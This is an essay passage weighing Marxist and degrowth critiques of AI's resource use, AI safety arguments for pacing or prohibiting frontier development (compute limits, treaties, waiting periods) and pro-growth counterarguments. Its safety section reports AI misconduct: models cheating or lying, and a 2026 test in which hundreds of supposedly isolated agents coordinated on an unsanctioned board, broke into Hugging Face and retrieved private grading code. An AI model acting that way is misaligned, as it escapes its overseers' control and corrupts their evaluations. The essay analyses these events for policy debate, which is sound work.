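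Some companies are arranging to escape that pressure. New Left Review's *After AI* describes a data centre deal that protects Meta if the promised superintelligence never arrives, and compares the lenders' position with the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. If Meta left, the lenders would bear more of the loss, and they or the building's owner would need another tenant. So debt doesn't force every company to keep using what it has built, but someone always has a reason to keep it in use.

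The four largest hyperscalers also have strong balance sheets and could probably survive writing off a large part of their AI investment. The claim that debt drives further expansion fits smaller operators better, since they depend on AI for most of their income. The Bank's warning concerns financial stability, so it supports what Marxists say about risky borrowing but is not evidence that the borrowing causes environmental damage.

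### Passing the costs to others

A company can expand more cheaply if other people bear the damage it causes. When a data centre lowers the water table or a mine poisons a river, the loss falls on the people who live there and doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Li regards this as a normal part of how capitalist companies grow.

Crawford and Otero explain that companies plan projects in several places at once and build where taxes are low and opposition is weak, so local governments compete to offer tax breaks and priority access to power and water. Because land and buildings are a small part of the cost, a company can move its equipment elsewhere when conditions change. Crawford compares the industry to hermit crabs, which leave their shells behind when they find larger ones. Otero used to work on fitting data centres into the cities around them, and now thinks it was naive to design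 a city around a building that might not stay in use.

Between countries, the main theory of how costs move is ecologically unequal exchange. This is trade in which poorer regions supply more materials, energy, land and labour than they receive in return. Because prices can hide the imbalance, researchers measure it in physical terms:

net transfer = resources used to produce exports − resources used to produce imports

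Suppose a country sells $1 million of metal and buys $1 million of servers. The trade balances in money terms, but if producing the metal took 500 tonnes of raw material and producing the servers took 50, the country has given up a net 450 tonnes. The same calculation works for energy, hectares of land and hours of work.

To show that AI depends on such exchange, researchers would have to trace the resources in a large sample of data centres back to their countries of origin, and count what those countries received in return, including AI services. A lasting imbalance across several resources would support the theory but wouldn't show exploitation, since a country with plenty of ore and no chip factories might choose this trade even if it could bargain freely. Researchers would also need evidence about power, such as much lower pay for equally productive work, or mining countries that tried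 to tax exports and had to give way.

Li applies the theory to AI but gives no figures for these flows. Davis and Stoneman (2024) report in *The Energized Enclosure of AI* that Kenyan workers who sorted violent and abusive material for OpenAI's models took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. These figures are evidence about the terms of one contract, and much weaker evidence about the overall exchange between countries.

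Crawford (2025), in *Eating the Future*, writes that the growth of computing repeats the pattern of earlier empires, which took from the Global South to enrich the North. Yet one of the essay's main examples is a mostly Black part of Memphis, Tennessee, beside a data centre with its own gas generators. China doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, since it mines and processes most of the rare earths and is also a leading AI power. The harms of AI often fall on people with little political influence, but rich countries also contain both people who gain from AI and people who lose.

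### Why these critics distrust "sustainable AI"

Engineers have proposed many ways to make AI less wasteful, such as reporting emissions, using smaller datasets, and training models when electricity demand is low. Hogan and Lepage-Richer argue in *Extractive AI* that such measures miss the main problem, writing that "AI's extractivism is not an accounting problem". They use "extractivism" to mean treating land, workers and public knowledge mainly as raw material for profit. They describe AI as an "agenda-setting" industry because its owners' plans determine what other industries and governments build.

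AI Now notes that in April 2025 President Trump signed an order to expand coal mining, citing demand from AI data centres as a justification. A perfectly accurate emissions report would record the extra coal but would not show whether the data centres were worth building.

Researchers usually distinguish AI for sustainability, such as software that helps run a power grid, from the sustainability of AI, which concerns the resources AI itself uses. In *The Problem of Sustainable AI* (2024), Paul Schütze of Osnabrück University in Germany objects that both leave out AI as an ideology, a set of shared beliefs that puts AI at the centre of any imaginable future. People who hold these beliefs will discuss how to use AI responsibly but won't seriously consider doing without it. For example, a city might compare three AI systems for managing traffic without asking whether it should run more buses.

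That is a useful warning about how people choose between options. Schütze also argues that sustainable AI mainly serves the interests of those already in power. This claim is less useful for judging a particular project, because software that cuts a power grid's waste by 5 per cent does so whatever its makers wanted.

Crawford and Li both try to give the argument a scientific basis. Crawford uses Marx's account of nineteenth-century farming, which Foster later named the "metabolic rift". Food carried nutrients from the countryside to the cities, where human waste polluted the streets and rivers while the fields lost their fertility. Crawford sees a similar break in AI, which takes in energy, water and human writing and returns pollution and poor-quality content, or "slop". Crawford predicts that AI will eventually collapse into nonsense as models learn from one another's output. Researchers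 have produced this effect in experiments, but AI models have continued to improve.

Li argues from thermodynamics that because all computing turns usable energy into waste heat, no gain in efficiency could make endless exponential growth sustainable on a planet with a "fixed entropy budget". The conclusion holds if growth continues for long enough, but the argument doesn't show whether AI is anywhere near that limit. The Earth receives new energy from the sun and radiates heat into space, and waste heat isn't specific to AI, since hospitals produce it too. Carbon emissions and shrinking aquifers are more immediate problems, and their size has to be measured. Li accepts that thermodynamics only describes the damage, which has social causes.

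Hogan and Lepage-Richer also dismiss warnings about human extinction, which they see as a way for technology executives to divert attention from present harms. This may be true of some executives, but it poorly explains why campaigners who want the same companies to stop building give these warnings too. Difficulty controlling AI is also less hypothetical than it was. The Bank of England discusses recent incidents that illustrate how hard AI agents are to control, and counts the growing risk of cyberattacks and technical failures as a threat to financial stability.

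### Whether ownership explains the boom

China poses the most obvious difficulty. Its Communist Party has far more control over companies than the American government does, and the country is building AI quickly. Foster praises Chinese regulation and the use of AI in factories, hospitals and public services, but concedes that Chinese data centres also consume vast resources and rely on the same mined metals.

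A Marxist can answer that China has large private technology companies and competes in a capitalist world economy. That is true, but this answer makes rivalry the cause, and rivalry doesn't require capitalism, as the Soviet weapons programmes showed. The comparison better supports the narrower claim that who controls AI affects what people use it for. But US export controls have restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy, so their interest in efficiency may come from scarcity as much as from socialism.

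Another difficulty is that ChatGPT's huge number of users is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are forcing an unwanted product on the public. The left-wing Sublation Magazine criticises Marxist economists for concentrating on profits and neglecting whether the new machinery is useful. Critics of the boom can reply that many people use AI free or below cost because investors are paying the difference, so the number of users shows that people like AI at that price, but not that they would pay for all the data centres under construction. When companies have to charge enough to replace their chips, the number of data centres left idle will show whether they judged demand correctly or overbuilt, as critics claim.

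Some versions of the theory would fit either result. The Corner House's *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* proposes that a single contradiction of capital can illuminate "all aspects" of the AI crisis, from water grabs to military targeting. In a Bianet interview, the environmental researcher Larry Lohmann says that capital looks for new machines when profits fall. But companies also buy new machines when profits are high. If the theory fits overbuilding, restraint and collapse equally well, none of them is evidence for it.

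The theory can be hard to test, as interest rates show. If the world had more capital than it could profitably use, one would expect borrowing to be cheap. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be helping to push real interest rates up, which suggests that capital is becoming scarcer. But a defender could say that there was a surplus until AI absorbed it. Testing that claim would require specifying in advance how to measure the surplus.

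Other parts of the argument are easier to test because they don't require settling what drives capitalism as a whole. If companies move to avoid paying for damage, stricter rules in one region should send new data centres to neighbouring regions with similar power and land. If private ownership causes overbuilding, public computing centres that face the same prices and rivals should expand more slowly.

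### Public ownership or less computing

Nearly all these writers want more democratic control, but they disagree on how much computing there should be. Li is the closest to degrowth, calling for ecological limits on total computing so that society computes only "enough". Li also wants democratic control of data centres and a shift from advertising and surveillance to public needs.

Davis and Stoneman suggest public ownership of AI infrastructure, open-source development and democratic control over AI's energy use. They also ask what AI would look like in a degrowth economy, and whether such an energy-intensive technology could fit into one. Crawford proposes cooperative ownership and different energy systems. Otero suggests making companies pay for the power stations and grid connections they need, and storing rarely used data in slower facilities that use less energy.

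AI Now is wary of public investment under present conditions, because a government that pays for data centres without controlling them mainly reduces the risk to their private owners. Foster advocates socialism, under which society would plan its use of machines and resources as a whole. Some socialists who see ownership as the main problem oppose data centre moratoria.

Public ownership would remove the need to earn a profit, but a public data centre with the same chips and workload would use just as much electricity. It might also grow larger than a private one. Voters could decide that every pupil should have a free AI tutor and every patient an AI second opinion, including the many people whom a private company could not serve at a profit. Degrowth advocates would still want a cap on total electricity use, and voters might reject it.

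## The AI safety case for slowing development

AI safety advocates care more about what is trained in a data centre than about who owns it or how much electricity it uses. They want delay because developers are improving AI's capabilities faster than anyone is learning to control it, and because nobody could undo the worst failures. Most say extra time is worth having only if people use it to do safety research, build new institutions and reach agreements between countries.

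### Why they don't want to learn from accidents

When ordinary software misbehaves, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code and change it. A large model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them exactly why it gave an answer or how it will act in a situation unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that developers still fail at much easier tasks than controlling a superintelligence. Users can trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models sometimes cheat at a task or lie about it.

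People normally make a technology safer by studying its failures, as when investigators examine a plane crash and manufacturers change later planes. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think humanity would probably survive even terrible misuse of AI, such as an attack with a new biological weapon. But if an AI system permanently took power from people, nobody could correct the mistake.

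They report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. These figures are opinions, since nobody has a record of past superintelligences to count. The case for delay doesn't need an exact figure, however. Roughly speaking, waiting is worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × what a catastrophe would destroy > benefits lost by waiting

Anyone who thinks everyone's life is at stake will accept a long delay in AI development to reduce the risk slightly. But if researchers learn nothing during the delay, the risk doesn't fall, and people go without new medicines for no benefit.

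Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act as agents and deceive people, so researchers have plenty to examine, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare to wait for decades. These estimates differ mostly because the two sides disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei also runs a company that would have to stop, which gives him inside knowledge but also a reason to prefer a short delay.

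A short delay would achieve more if AI could do the safety research itself, as some companies hope. Scher and colleagues consider relying on this an irresponsible gamble. A system too weak to be dangerous may also be unable to solve the safety problem, and people would have to trust or control a stronger one before they had the solution.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's research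 computers and retrieved private grading code.

The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents, but weaker evidence that AI will try to disempower humanity. Safety advocates would reply that even an agent pursuing only a good score has a reason to seize computers and avoid supervision.

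Other events that summer concerned misuse. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The writer Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI, attributes the order to the models' cybersecurity capabilities. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of similar concerns, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). So governments and companies can hold a model back for a few weeks, though neither case shows whether they would do so for years.

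According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), by September a UN-backed scientific panel was warning that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries had declared that AI must stay under human control.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The best-known early proposal was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which they did not do. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that other research could continue and existing systems could stay in use. Companies were meant to use the pause to agree on how to proceed safely. As a precedent, the institute cited biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, set rules for them.

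In October 2025 the institute released a shorter and more ambitious statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* appeared. They included five Nobel laureates, the nationalist commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

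The signatories don't all describe the proposed prohibition the same way. One, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it merely requires adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In practice, a safety requirement is a ban for as long as nobody can meet it.

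In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure is less reliable, because it appears to count everyone who didn't choose unregulated development, including people who wanted only a few more rules.

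The statement is a single sentence, so it doesn't specify which training runs or experiments to prohibit or who would check. Researchers who have tried to answer those questions usually start with computer chips.

### Why compute is the preferred lever

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four properties that make compute easier to govern:

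- **Detectable:** large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a big building that uses a lot of power.
- **Excludable:** a supplier can refuse to sell someone chips, but can't make people forget an algorithm.
- **Quantifiable:** inspectors can measure and verify how much compute somebody has used.
- **Concentrated in supply:** a few companies dominate the design of the chips, their manufacture, and the machines that print their circuits.

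A rough formula shows why inspectors can set numerical limits:

training compute = number of chips × calculations per second × seconds × share of capacity used

The number of chips limits what a developer can train in a given time. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on computing power could invade privacy or concentrate power, and that some small, specialised models may be dangerous despite using little of it.

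Monitoring compute helps enforce even rules that don't mention it. Suppose a law bars a company from using its newest model for research for three months. The company could break the law on chips that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies regularly report what they use their compute for and that independent auditors check the reports.

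These controls apply to how chips are used. Refusing permission for a data centre is much less targeted, and may only move the chips elsewhere.

### What a treaty would restrict

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the simple calculations that chips carry out, and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. A recent frontier model takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a hundred times the upper limit. Even DeepSeek's comparatively cheap R1 took about four times that limit.

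Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in a common training format. If a developer achieved half that rate, the 16 would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small secret cluster could therefore train a modest model, but would need years to train a prohibited one.

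Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. The draft uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what once took 10²⁴. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the compute required about sevenfold.

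The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise argues that progress would continue through data and algorithms if governments controlled only compute. The treaty's drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find violations. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because satellites can't detect research as they can data centres.

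Coalition members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against anyone who kept working towards superintelligence, and could then disrupt the work directly. The conditions for lifting the restrictions would include years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that its methods worked. Until then, companies could keep running existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

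AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a gentler agreement, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the equipment for checking might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new one. The plan's creators give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. One of them thinks that even if it happened, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent.

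### Slowing down without stopping

In 2026, support for delay spread to people inside AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reports that the company wanted an option to slow or pause if the risks grew. In July, 1,386 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Like the critics of growth, they think competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone.

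"Pacing" means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability, which need not involve stopping development. Amodei has proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then setting common limits among developers in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with his call to slow down. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it an argument for concentrating power in Anthropic.

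In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but supports a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors, which would give people time to examine each model before it affected the next.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay such measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers waiting periods and a postponed training run, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute used to make models more capable.

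| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continues | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day waiting period for each new model, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months |
| A 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year |

The rows don't all measure the delay to the same event. For example, the figures for waiting periods are for the delay to full automation of AI research, while the cap would delay the very rapid progress that might follow. The figures are also uncertain because they come from a model of a process that nobody has yet seen in full. The ranking is still useful because it suggests that postponing a single training run achieves little if the researchers continue their other work.

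Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate with China. A conditional pause, which begins only when some warning sign appears, would sacrifice less if the danger turned out to be distant. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the sign might come too late.

Licensing would make developers show that a system is safe before they build or sell it. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants licences at both stages, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests and a legal power to block dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either.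 Unless they admit this and refuse every licence for one, they might approve something dangerous.

### Spare chips and rivals

Some people who take these dangers seriously think a pause could make them worse. One reason is hardware overhang, the computing power that accumulates while developers are not allowed to use it for larger models. If total capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year during a two-year pause, there would be almost seven times as much compute at the end. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, developers could suddenly do about 60 times as much as before.

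The danger is that the increase in compute after the pause would come all at once, leaving safety researchers no intermediate models to learn from. AI wouldn't necessarily end up more capable than it would have been without the pause. Compute for frontier training has been growing almost fivefold a year, so two years at that rate would have brought an even larger increase.

Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit in stages and testing the models at each stage. Restricting research would also prevent some of the jump. But proposals that leave the chips in place can't remove the danger. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. Under their 15 per cent cap, it would move most of that compute to serving customers and safety work. If the cap ended, the company could more than quadruple the compute it uses for capabilities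 research almost immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their treaty. If countries destroyed the chips and the factories, a government that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

A pause could also help developers who ignore it, so most advocates want rules that bind the whole industry. Countries have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese developer caught up. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up, but that argument doesn't apply to a pause lasting years. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position, but thinks adjusting the speed of development could avoid this.

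Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones and might steal American algorithms, so a US slowdown would leave them less to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Both replies support a slowdown better than a long halt. During a halt, Chinese companies could still do their own research, and the United States would get little from its extra chips if it had agreed not to use them for frontier development. Lifland accepts that if China refused a deal and kept racing, the United States should resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

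### Why resource use plays no part in the argument

The safety case does not depend on how much electricity, water or metal AI uses. The institute's announcement of the 2025 statement lists job losses, lost freedoms, threats to national security and human extinction, but no environmental damage. Its answers about the 2023 letter mention environmental degradation only as one of the present harms that it also considers serious. Masley thinks the public greatly exaggerates the environmental harm from data centres, but he still fears that AI could enable a totalitarian world government or pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

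Many of these advocates also want the growth that AI could bring. Amodei expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and make economies grow much faster. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, signed the employees' statement and predicts enormous benefits from turning energy into compute and compute into intelligence. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign for a global slowdown, says AI could be either the best or the last thing ever to happen to humanity.

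AI safety proposals could leave resource use much as it is. In Larsen and Dean's example, the chips keep running, but the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict training far more severely, which might reduce demand for new chips, but companies could still build monitored data centres to run existing models for more people. The US moratorium bill quotes safety advocates' statements in support of a halt to data centre construction, although neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement calls for one.

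## The case for continuing to build

Safety advocates accept that slowing AI would delay some of its benefits. People who want to keep building AI think that both groups of critics underestimate those benefits, and that the harms of AI are easier to fix than the harms of doing without it, but they agree on little else. Ecomodernists expect technology to reduce human pressure on nature, and green-growth economists think an economy can grow while its emissions fall. Some heads of AI laboratories promise cures and abundance for everyone. Effective accelerationists oppose almost any restraint on technology, and many politicians who work on national security worry about China.

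### The emissions AI could avoid

*An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015) argues that people can leave more of nature alone if they farm, build and generate power more intensively. It predates ChatGPT, but AI fits the argument because it can help reduce the energy wasted for lack of information. A power line, for example, can carry more current on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one. Operators who don't know how hot a line is have to assume the worst conditions, but sensors and software can calculate its actual limit hour by hour.

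The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has tried to add up savings of this kind in *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency calculates that such tools could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing lines, which is more than it expects data centres' demand to grow by 2030. Better control of heating and cooling can cut a building's energy use by around 10 per cent. Better routes and driving save 5 to 10 per cent of a vehicle's fuel, and a better fuel mix makes a cement works at least 2 per cent more efficient.

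The IEA estimates that known applications like these would avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 if they spread widely through industry, transport and buildings. That is 4 or 5 per cent of all emissions from energy, and nearly five times the 300 million tonnes that the IEA then expected data centres to emit that year.

Materials research might add to the total. Scientists have made only 0.01 per cent of the candidate materials for next-generation solar panels, and AI can predict which of the rest are worth testing. The IEA leaves possible breakthroughs out of its estimate and warns that getting an invention to market is often harder than making it.

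### Why the savings don't cancel the footprint

The estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes depends on companies and governments overcoming most of the present barriers, such as missing data and old equipment without sensors. AI would have to manage 50 to 70 per cent of road freight, depending on the country. The IEA allows for places that will still lack the necessary infrastructure, but it ignores rebound effects. It says that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure such wide adoption, so the savings in 2035 could be marginal.

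A year later, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) raised the projection for data centre emissions to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Offsetting that would require at least a quarter of the potential savings.

These figures are not equally certain. Data centres' emissions in 2024, about 180 million tonnes, are an estimate of what has already happened. The projection for 2035 is less certain, but it starts from the servers that companies are buying and the sites they are building. The savings estimate is based on results from individual factories, vehicles and buildings, and depends on a great many others copying them. The IEA includes data centres in its main energy scenarios but leaves the savings out, and it warns that the effects "cannot simply be combined". The possible savings therefore should not be subtracted from data centres' emissions as if they had already been achieved.

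Companies are often less careful. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), written for a group of campaign organisations, clean-energy analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims that AI benefits the climate, from companies such as Google and Microsoft and institutions including the IEA. Only 26 per cent of the claims cited academic papers, and 36 per cent cited no evidence at all, according to CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*. The campaigners fairly call the 74 per cent that cited no academic papers "unproven", but calling them a "hoax" goes too far, because they may still be true.

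One of the weaker claims came from Google, which said that its tool for mapping how much solar power a site could produce would help partners cut emissions by six million tonnes. *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI's Climate Benefits* (Global Warming is Real, 2026) explains that this is roughly the amount all the solar installations would avoid, including any that people would have built without the tool.

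A more serious objection, made in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Climate Hoax*, is that most of the claimed climate benefits come from older, "traditional" AI systems, which use much less energy than consumer chatbots. Joshi found no example of a chatbot such as ChatGPT producing large, verifiable cuts in emissions. If a modest program can run a building's heating, society could get most of these benefits without most of the new data centres.

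Supporters of building can reasonably respond by citing an IEA survey in which energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using AI. Large language models write software, so they could help a small factory install a control system that it could never have afforded to commission. The savings from this older kind of AI would then be partly due to the new data centres. But this is still a prediction, and the IEA's estimate doesn't test it.

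### Whether climate policy lacks technology or political will

O'Neill and colleagues would object even if every application worked as promised, because they think climate policy lacks political will more than technology. The IEA's list of barriers partly supports them. Many of the obstacles to saving energy with AI involve regulation, training and access to data, and a more capable model can't change a law that restricts access to a factory's data.

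Recent events offer evidence for both sides. Evans (2026) reports on the climate news site Carbon Brief that the COP31 climate talks in Turkey failed to adopt a goal of meeting 35 per cent of energy demand with electricity by 2035. The world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Governments have known for decades how to reduce emissions, but they again declined to commit themselves.

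Yet many of the same governments are turning to electricity anyway. The crisis over the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil and gas route, has made imported fuel look dangerous, and the IEA's director says it is "turbocharging" electrification. Global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. Electric cars and solar panels offer a way out of an oil crisis only because their prices have fallen over the past twenty years, and policies need less political will when the technology they rely on is cheaper.

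The post-growth reply is therefore strong where good alternatives already exist, as with coal power, and weaker where they still cost too much, as with much of the cement industry. An ecomodernist can fairly call for AI research into better cement, but that doesn't justify every data centre, and most people using chatbots today are not doing this kind of research.

### Growth, medicine and the cost of waiting

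Green-growth economists make a broader case. In *Growth for Good* (2022), Alessio Terzi argued that dealing with climate change requires growth and the innovation it brings. A growing economy can pay for power lines, hospitals and flood defences without cutting other spending. Growth also helps people live with the warming that has already happened. Evans reports that global demand for cooling is set to overtake demand for heating in 2026, and a family that can afford air conditioning is more likely to survive a heatwave.

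On this view, people will die for lack of AI, though nobody will be able to say who they were. The IEA credits AI with mapping protein structures, which matter for designing drugs, 45,000 times faster than before. If AI leads to a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year, and a pause delays it by two years, 200,000 people die who would have lived. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called letting people die for want of such AI "a form of murder".

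Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI to bring "radical abundance", a world in which one person's gain need not be another's loss. Effective accelerationists go further. O'Neill and colleagues, who oppose the movement, say its supporters believe that everything good comes from growth, that free markets are the best way to run a technological society, and that intelligence and energy use should drive each other upwards without limit.

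O'Neill and colleagues are more troubled by the accelerationists' faith in markets than by their faith in technology. They also fear that very cheap goods would lead people to consume until ecosystems collapsed, and they cite evidence that the endless pursuit of pleasure can leave people unable to enjoy anything. This last worry may apply to people who already have everything they need, but it has little relevance to a patient waiting for a cancer drug.

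Their better reply is about who gains from AI. The IEA cites OECD modelling in which AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person in major economies over the next decade. The largest gains go to countries with good digital infrastructure and big finance, technology and professional services industries. Those are mostly rich countries, where degrowth advocates think more income improves wellbeing least. Growth in California doesn't by itself help people in Lagos afford air conditioners, though poorer countries might still get cheaper medicines and better weather forecasts.

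The medical argument also has a gap. The protein-mapping system, AlphaFold, does one job, and neither O'Neill and colleagues nor Scher and colleagues want to stop specialised tools like it. The loss from pausing frontier models would be the additional progress that more general systems would have brought. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, that loss is enormous. Nobody can measure it in advance, but advocates of a decades-long pause can't count it as zero.

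### Data centres as customers for clean power

A wind farm costs a lot to build and little to run, so before lending the money, a bank wants to know who will buy the electricity. A technology company can sign a contract, called a power purchase agreement, to buy it at a fixed price for years. According to the IEA, the technology sector accounted for around 40 per cent of the renewable power purchase agreements that companies signed in 2025.

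Technology companies also back power sources that are still unproven. By January 2026, plans to supply data centres from small nuclear reactors had reached 45 gigawatts, up from 25 at the end of 2024, although the first reactors are not expected to start before about 2030. If early orders bring the price down, later buyers will benefit too. Unlike AI chips, a power station would still be useful decades after the AI boom ended.

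Some of these contracts add more power to the grid than others. Microsoft's agreement with the power company Constellation supports the restart of an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Amazon has agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant, which was already running. Power that goes to Amazon is no longer available to other customers, who may have to replace it with gas.

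Even a contract for new supply can overstate how much renewable power a data centre uses. Suppose a data centre runs day and night, and its owner buys as much solar electricity over the year as the site consumes. The company's accounts show entirely renewable power, but at night the servers run on whatever plants are operating. Google and Microsoft aim to match their electricity use with low-emissions power hour by hour by 2030. The IEA finds that matching 80 per cent of use hourly can cost about the same as matching over a year, but that covering the rest costs more because it needs storage.

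Clean power that only meets new demand doesn't close any coal plants, and data centre operators are also buying a lot of gas. They and their suppliers have planned over 100 gigawatts of gas plants at data centre sites, though the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts to be supplying data centres by 2030. It expects gas to provide almost as much of their electricity as renewables by then.

Data centres can finance clean power, but they don't do so automatically. A government could let companies build them only if the companies paid for new low-emissions supply that matched the centres' electricity use hour by hour. The World Economic Forum's *Building Resilient and Scalable AI Value Chains* (2026) similarly accepts that companies will keep building, but urges governments and industry to plan energy, water, minerals and land together. Many critics of particular data centres could accept such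 conditions. Degrowth advocates would still ask whether the new clean power should go to other uses, such as heating homes.

### If one country stops

In a 2025 interview with The New York Times, US Vice-President JD Vance asked what would happen if the United States paused AI development and China did not. People can make this argument without believing that AI is safe, as long as they believe a rival's AI would be worse. They expect that if American companies stop, the technology will arrive anyway, and another government will decide how armies and police forces use it.

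This is a good reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker objection to the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, under which both countries stop and each checks on the other. Vance's supporters can answer that China might cheat, so the real disagreement is about inspection.

The argument also assumes that China is racing the United States to AGI. The IEA reports that China's strategy gives priority to using AI in factories, science and services, rather than to building the best model or reaching AGI first. If that is right, an American pause on frontier training is less likely to hand superintelligence to China. But those priorities could change, especially if Chinese developers saw a chance to take the lead.

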